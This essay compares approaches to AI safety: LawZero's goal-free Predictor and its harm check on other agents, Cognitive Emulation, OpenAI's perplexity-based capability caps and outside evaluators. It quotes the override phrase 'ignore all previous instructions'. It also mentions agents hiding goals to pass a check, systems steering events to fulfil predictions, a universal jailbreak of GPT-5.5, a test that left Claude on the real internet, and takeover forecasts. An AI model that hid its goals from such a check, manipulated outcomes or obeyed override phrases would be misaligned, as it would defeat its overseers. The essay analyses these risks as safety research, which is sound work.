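LawZero intends the sorting to stop the system from imitating people. An ordinary language model trained on a story about a scheming robot learns to write what the robot would say. The Predictor would instead learn that someone wrote those words and look for the best explanation of why. LawZero expects this to weaken familiar jailbreaks too. If a user types "ignore all previous instructions", the Predictor should treat it as evidence that someone typed those words, not as an order. LawZero concedes that this needs more study.

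In the second part, the Predictor tries to approximate

*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*),

the probability that a statement *y* is true, given the context *x* and the dataset *D*. For difficult questions, another component, the Explainer, suggests facts that might matter, and the system averages over the possibilities. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will fail within ten years, and the Explainer suggests that its cables may have corroded. If the chance of corrosion is 20%, and the bridge would fail 50% of the time with corrosion and 1% of the time without it, the answer is

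0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108,

or about 11%. An engineer could also see that the answer depends on the cables and go and inspect them.

The third part addresses self-fulfilling predictions. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make sure it does. A system rewarded for predictions that came true after people read them could similarly learn to influence events to make its predictions come true. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers if someone asks, but its training does not reward one effect over another.

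The fourth part compares the chance of harm if the system answers, *p*₁, with the chance if it doesn't, *p*₀. The system stays silent if

ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)) > α,

where α is a limit that people choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor thinks it has a 55% chance of working, but also that saying so has a 30% chance of causing harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the difference would be about 3.75. With α set at 0.1, an answer could raise the chance of harm only from 1% to about 1.1%, so the system would refuse.

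The same check could control other companies' AI agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before the agent may install it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which introduced Scientist AI, cautioned that such a check might not guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals.

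### How strong is the case for Scientist AI?

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They reason that a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to get a catastrophe past the check, and that nothing in its training encourages this. Suppose it would take ten such mistakes, each with a one in ten chance of happening by accident. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of all ten happening together is one in 10 billion. But if a single flaw can cause all ten, the chance is that of the flaw. They argue that few of the Predictors that training could produce would make coordinated mistakes, but researchers would need to test this on real systems.

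The proof also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or from people misusing an honest Predictor. It measures safety by what the data imply, so a danger that the data don't reveal could be missed. The paper gives requirements for the program that sorts facts from communication acts, but not a finished method for building it. LawZero therefore has a detailed theoretical argument for Scientist AI, but hasn't demonstrated that it works as well as a frontier model.

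Bengio has said that the AI doing the checking must be "at least as smart" as the agent it checks, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He planned to use open-source models to show that the method works, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the frontier models, which would be expensive. If LawZero succeeds, someone will therefore have to build a frontier system. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) adds that if the checker is as capable as the agent and costs about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent.

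LawZero started with $30 million, and its backers included the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences. In September 2026, it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin (LawZero, 2026). Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*. The total is less than a twentieth of what SSI has raised. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. Public money protects it from market pressure but could expose it to government pressure, since both governments said they wanted more control over their own AI.

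The most serious objection is that a good predictor can be made into an agent. Someone could write a short program that lists possible actions, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, carries out the most promising one and repeats. The program would pursue the goal even though the Predictor had none. The program couldn't list every email or piece of code that might help, but an ordinary language model could suggest some, and the Predictor would make that model more effective by picking out the best suggestions.

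Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use the Predictor in an agent, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggested making a safer agent this way. LawZero proposes putting any goals in separate code, the Scaffold, so that people can inspect them and the Predictor can check each action. This makes hidden goals less likely if the operator is careful, but a thief or a reckless company could write different code without the check.

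Even a careful operator sometimes has to choose between predictions that would each be accurate once published. For example, if a trusted system predicts that a bank will probably survive, customers might stay calm and the bank would survive, but if it predicts that the bank will probably fail, they might withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Whoever picks the prediction then also picks the outcome. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that in LawZero's design this kind of choice arises in the Scaffold, not the Predictor. Bengio and his colleagues want people to write down the rule for such choices in advance and let others audit it, which would make the decision visible but still require someone to make it.

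### Limiting what a system can do

A developer can also try to build a system that lacks dangerous abilities. Conjecture called its version Cognitive Emulation and, according to Singh, intended people to be able to understand and control the system's reasoning. For example, a system that checks whether two medicines are safe together might look up each one, compare their effects on the liver and report any conflict. A pharmacist could follow every step, and a system that could do only this couldn't plan a cyberattack.

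This kind of control takes time. If a task has 200 steps and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes nearly seven hours. Checking a random tenth of the steps takes only 40 minutes, but will miss a single bad step 90% of the time. A company that works this way would struggle to compete with one that lets a general model finish the job unsupervised. There is little public evidence of what Conjecture built or how well it worked, so we can judge Cognitive Emulation only as a proposal.

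Developers use narrow protective models, including the classifiers that block dangerous requests to Fable 5. These help control a frontier model but don't replace it. Leaving dangerous data out of training, as Evo 2's developers did, limits what the model itself can do, though further training can undo part of the effect. A narrow system can also be dangerous within its own field, as researchers showed when they reversed a tool designed to reduce toxicity.

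Sutskever told Patel that superintelligent systems could be narrow too. He imagined one company's AI becoming very good at litigation and another's at a different complicated field, because each would have invested heavily in learning it. Patel objected that the first company to build such a fast learner could have copies of it learn every job. Sutskever found the argument valid but had a strong intuition that things would turn out differently. If Patel is right, these systems would stay narrow only as long as their owners found that profitable. Sutskever also wanted a cap on the power of the strongest systems but wasn't sure how to impose one.

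OpenAI has since proposed a cap of this kind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

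perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If it always gave the right word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity would be 4. At 1/3, it would be 3, so lower is better.

Perplexity is useful for this because developers can calculate it with little computing power and compare it over time, and OpenAI has begun to publish its own figures. But a model's perplexity depends on the text it predicts and how the developer divides that text into pieces, so companies would need to agree on both. More importantly, a developer can make a model much better at hacking by giving it better tools or more time to think, without changing how well it predicts text. OpenAI acknowledges that developers would need other tests as well. It is also proposing a standard for companies to share, and has not promised to keep to a limit regardless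 of what its rivals do.

### Working on other developers' models

An organisation that trains no frontier model can't release a dangerous one, and adds less to the pressure on other companies. Some supporters of this approach want start-ups to do more of the safety work. They argue that customers and investors can provide far more money than donors, that start-ups soon learn from paying customers whether a tool works, and that investors will fund risky experiments that a cautious charity would avoid.

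These incentives can also lead a start-up away from its purpose. Customers pay for tools that solve their problems with current models, and the same tools may fail on much stronger ones. Many start-ups hope a larger company will buy them. If the most likely buyer is a frontier developer, a safety start-up has a reason to keep its best methods secret, even though publishing them would protect more people.

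METR shows how much influence an organisation can have without a frontier model. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that many people changed their forecasts after METR published its findings on Anthropic's pace in November 2026. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now had AI's self-improvement taking off in 2027, and Paul Christiano wrote of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz thought that people had changed their forecasts too much. Still, METR had given them evidence that was missing from Anthropic's own public reports.

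Two security companies have done useful work without special access. VulnCheck counted Glasswing repairs and Socket criticized OpenAI's launch announcement, both using public information. But this kind of work is possible only when developers or other testers have already published the necessary information.

Testers can also contribute to harm, as happened when the misunderstanding with Irregular left Claude connected to the real internet. Developers often use the same testing company, so one mistake by that company can affect several of them at once.

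The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on the companies that build the models. When the British AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) explains that the institute couldn't verify that the final version was secure. OpenAI also didn't have to follow the institute's advice. A small start-up would have even less influence than a government body with unusual expertise.

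A private tester may also depend on developers for money. If three developers each provide 30% of its revenue, one harsh report could cost it almost a third of its income. A company that sells security tools to hundreds of hospitals would lose little income by offending any one of them. But if it builds its tools on Claude or GPT, it pays Anthropic or OpenAI for each request, which helps fund their next models.

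Evaluators' access may be improving. OpenAI has introduced what Zvi Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded evaluators" (*AI #195*), following its September pledge. Evaluators who work inside a company can see problems earlier than those who get a finished model days before launch, but the company can still end the arrangement.

### Comparing the four designs

Organisations could combine these approaches. SSI could let METR test its models in confidence, which would partly make up for its lack of users. A frontier company could use LawZero's Predictor to check its agents, if the Predictor turns out to work.

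| Design | Harm it removes | Main remaining risk | Source of money | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build without selling (SSI) | Public misuse, and pressure to launch one product after another | Theft, internal accidents, and a powerful system that few outsiders have tested | Private investors, including Nvidia | No model, product or paper as of mid-November 2026 |
| Predict without goals (Scientist AI) | Goals that a system develops in training | Misuse, honest mistakes, and people who turn the Predictor into an agent | Donors, then Canada and Germany | A proof that depends on untested assumptions |
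| Limit abilities (Cognitive Emulation and narrow models) | Harm that requires the missing abilities | Further training that restores them, misuse within the system's field, and competition from general models | Private investment, or a frontier company's own budget | Little public evidence on Cognitive Emulation, and partial success with Evo 2 |
| Train no frontier model (METR, VulnCheck and others) | Harm from releasing a frontier model of one's own | Developers that restrict access or ignore findings, and accidents during tests | Donors, governments and customers, sometimes including frontier developers | Published investigations that found serious problems, but no power to stop a release |
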